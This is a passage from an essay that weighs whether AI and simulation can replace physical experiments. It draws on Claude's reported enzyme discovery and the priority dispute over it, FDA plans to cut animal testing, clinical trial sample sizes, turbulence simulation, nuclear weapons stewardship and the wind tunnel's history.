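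Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 software agents, each running Claude, searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this kind of enzyme and picked 20 to examine more closely. One agent noticed the repeats beside one of those 20. Anthropic estimated that the same analysis would take an expert weeks or months.

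Human scientists did all the laboratory work. The search also drew on DNA that other researchers had collected from oceans, soil and other habitats. To check whether the viruses use the repeats, Claude retrieved the raw data from a 2022 experiment in which another group had recorded the viral RNA inside an infected microbe. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Anthropic's first experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program it as they do CRISPR, but no outside scientists had reviewed the results when the company announced them.

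A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes since 2022, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times. He had not yet published his work on them. Over the past three years he and his colleagues had used Claude for coding and writing, and had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that seemed to show that Claude had been extensively involved in his research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems.

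Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that, according to the company, earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an accompanying protein. Mestre said his group had found the repeats and the protein more than a year earlier.

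He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the company's scientists had brought a good deal of prior knowledge to the search and guided it more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas said that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Anthropic had not published the exact prompts, which outsiders would need to judge how much the scientists had guided the search.

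Who is right matters a great deal to whether this case shows that AI can replace experiments. If nothing from Copenhagen reached Claude, Mestre's unpublished work is close to an ideal blind test, because two groups found the same system separately and one of them needed less than a day. If his material did reach the model, the search reproduced a known result, as the calculations for the X-24C had done in the 1980s. If the scientists directed the search closely, the agents did the tedious part of a job that experts had already defined. Comparing 21 hours with four years would be unfair in all three cases, since Mestre's group spent much of its time studying the enzymes after finding them.

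The dispute may also affect who supplies data. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate to enter unpublished results into such tools. Mestre said he was moving his projects from Claude to other models.

In all three versions, a search of existing records produced a candidate, and the next step is slow laboratory work. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that, in his experience, most of the effort goes into turning a curious pattern into something useful.

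### What one more test costs, and who must accept the answer

Tunnel testing was such a small part of an aircraft programme's cost that makers had little reason to give it up. Medical tests make up a larger share of development costs, so developers have more reason to replace them.

| Test | Cost or size | Time | Who must accept a calculation in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data point in a wind tunnel | Roughly $10 to $176 | Seconds to half a minute | The design team; the aviation authority for the final shape |
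| Laboratory test of new binders | About 19 to 29 designs per target at typical success rates | Weeks | The company's own scientists |
| Animal safety studies of an antibody drug | Typically 144 primates, at tens of thousands of dollars each | Up to six months for the longest studies | The FDA |
| Trials on people | Tens to thousands of patients | Years | The FDA and its foreign counterparts |

According to The Capitol Forum, the primates for one antibody programme would cost $7.2 million, at $50,000 an animal. A company that could do without them would save a lot of money on every drug, so drug companies have an incentive that was missing in aircraft design.

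Animal tests are also easier to replace because they are poor substitutes for tests in people. The FDA chose antibodies for its first attempt partly because human and animal immune systems differ, and an antibody that is harmless in a monkey may not be harmless in a person. Wind tunnels have a similar limitation when they test at a lower Reynolds number than the aircraft meets in flight. The differences between species also make computer models harder to validate. Engineers who check a model against animal results may build the errors in those results into the model, and the human results that would settle the matter come mainly from clinical trials.

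The FDA is in one respect better placed than the 1975 forecasters, since it decides for itself whether to accept the replacement for animal tests. But its plan is only partly a forecast about computers. The FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies* lists computational modelling beside laboratory tests on human cells and organs-on-chips, which are small devices that hold living human tissue. These laboratory tests are physical experiments, so if the plan succeeds, much of the testing may still be physical, with human cells and tissue in place of animals.

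Progress is hard to measure so far. FDA (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had met its key first-year goals, but the agency was assessing its own work, and launching an initiative does not in itself reduce animal use. pharmaphorum reports one concrete step, which is to shorten six-month antibody studies in non-rodent animals to three months when shorter studies justify it. Scientists and lawyers told The Capitol Forum that a full change might take longer than the agency's timetable. There is some precedent for delay. Altasciences, a contract laboratory with a commercial interest in drug testing, traces such plans to 2004 and to a programme that several American agencies formally launched in 2008.

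Clinical trials are harder to shorten. Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so that companies need huge studies to detect the benefit. The arithmetic supports him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual standard of significance, a trial that compares two groups needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

patients in each, where $\Delta$ is the average benefit and $\sigma$ the ordinary variation between patients. If the benefit is a fifth of that variation, the trial needs 400 patients per group. If it is four-fifths, 25 are enough. A company that used AI to find much better drugs could therefore run much smaller trials, without simulating a single patient.

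That reasoning covers only a drug's benefit. If a drug causes a dangerous side effect in one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case, however well the drug works. Fiona Marshall of the drug company Novartis suggested in January that AI could eventually take five years off the average time for discovery, but that nobody could bypass human safety trials with an algorithm, according to Fortune.

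If discovery takes five years and trials take ten, eliminating discovery would cut the time per drug only from fifteen years to ten. Amodei answers that many projects can run in parallel. Developing a hundred drugs at once would greatly speed up progress even if each spent ten years in trials, provided there were enough money and patients for all of them. He also notes that Covid vaccines, which were urgently needed and had a large effect, reached approval in nine months.

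In an interview reported by Hvylya, Hassabis said he plans first to build the platform that designs drugs, then to persuade regulators that its predictions are reliable enough to shorten the trials. To persuade them, he would need a long record of predictions that later trials confirmed. The National Research Council committee made much the same point about flow codes in 1983.

### Where simulation did take over

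Basic research on turbulence is the clearest case, and it uses the same equations that proved too hard for the aircraft designers. In *Computers and turbulence*, Jiménez (2019) judges that most theoretical advances in the physics of turbulence now probably come from simulation. His colleagues use direct numerical simulation, which has no turbulence model that could introduce errors, and he regards such a calculation as essentially equivalent to an experiment.

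A simulation can also be more informative than an experiment. An experimenter knows only what the instruments recorded, whereas a simulation must compute the velocity everywhere, so researchers can go back years later and examine something they had not thought of. One experiment on flow near a wall measured flat slices, where the flow seemed to consist of broad layers with thin fronts between them. Jiménez shows with simulated data that the full three-dimensional regions are shaped like tubes.

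Computers took over slowly. The first direct simulation of turbulence appeared in 1972 and tracked about 32,000 quantities. The first of turbulent flow between two walls came in 1987 and used four million grid points. Jiménez estimates that computers become 1,000 times faster every fifteen years, so a calculation that takes months can run overnight about twelve years later.

Basic researchers had an advantage over designers, because they could choose their flow. The cost of simulating flow between walls grows as $Re_\tau^{15/4}$, where $Re_\tau$ is a Reynolds number that uses the friction at the wall. The largest simulation Jiménez plots reached 5,200, and he puts the fuselage of a medium-sized airliner at about 40,000. Closing that gap would take

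$$\left(\frac{40{,}000}{5{,}200}\right)^{15/4} \approx 2{,}100$$

times as much arithmetic, or about 17 years of faster computers at his rate, and that would buy the flow over a plain wall, with no wing or flaps. But Jiménez estimates that the basic questions need a value of only about 10,000. A physicist can stop there. An aircraft designer has to simulate the aircraft that the company is going to sell, and must then satisfy people who will be liable if it crashes, while a physicist has only to convince other physicists.

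The United States came to depend on simulation for its nuclear weapons because the government stopped test explosions, not because simulation had made them unnecessary. Testing ended in September 1992, after more than 1,000 explosions, and the weapons laboratories then bought some of the fastest computers in the world to predict how ageing weapons would behave. The laboratories could manage without explosions partly because they had the records of all the earlier ones and kept their weapons close to designs they had already tested. They also kept running physical experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, including some that compress plutonium with conventional explosives and others that use giant lasers.

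The directors of the laboratories that do the calculations also judge the results, advising the government each year on whether the weapons still work and whether a test is necessary. Nobody has exploded a weapon to check, so whether the method has succeeded is a matter of expert judgement. An airliner, by contrast, gets its full-scale test on its first flight. The closest parallel to the weapons case in aerodynamics is the prediction in Malik and Bushnell's report that manufacturers would give up tunnels entirely only if the government closed them.

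Progress has been faster in mathematics, which has no physical experiments to replace. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* (November 2026), Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

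### Reasons to discount the comparison

Research on AI has more in common with mathematics than with aircraft design. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher trains a model with it and measures the result. The training run is the process being studied rather than a simulation of it, so there are no tunnel walls to correct for, no turbulence model to rely on, and no separate physical experiment for computers to replace. If AI systems learn to plan and run such work well, the obstacles that kept wind tunnels open would do little to slow them, and the main limit would be the supply of computing.

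AI research shares a few of the wind tunnel's problems. Large training runs are expensive, so researchers try their ideas on small models first, and an idea that works at small scale may fail at full size. Engineers face the same problem when they test a 1/30-scale wing. Training runs also can't establish how people will use or misuse a finished model.

AI might also make physical experiments faster without replacing them, which is what Amodei mainly expects. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. Scientists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. If they lacked the idea, counting experiments is the wrong way to estimate how much AI could help. Others might go further than Amodei, who thinks part of each experiment's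 delay is irreducible. Nobody has shown that a very large number of capable researchers could not find ways to get the same answer in hours.

However, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to doing the awkward, one-off tasks that a good student performs almost by instinct. Anthropic says it is investing in ways for its agents to operate laboratory equipment safely. If that works, biology labs may become more productive and still have plenty of work, as wind tunnels did.

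The case of the wind tunnel is also weak evidence about forecasts in general, since people remember it because it failed. Suppose there have been 50 confident forecasts that computers would replace some physical test. If only one in ten failed, the chance that at least one of the 50 did is

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

If nine in ten such forecasts failed, someone looking for a failure would be practically certain to find one. They would also find one if failures were much less common, so finding one is almost no evidence of how often such forecasts fail. The wind tunnel case can supply a list of obstacles to look for in a new field, and several of those are weaker in medicine than they were in aircraft design.

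Computers have replaced some physical experiments. From the 1940s to the 1960s the US Army Corps of Engineers built a scale model of the Mississippi and its tributaries that covered about 200 acres, and ran water through it to predict floods. It had largely stopped using the model by the early 1970s, as computers took over the work. Engineers could check the calculations against gauges along the real river, which changed little from year to year. Chapman, Mark and Pirtle could have cited this example in support of their 1975 forecast.
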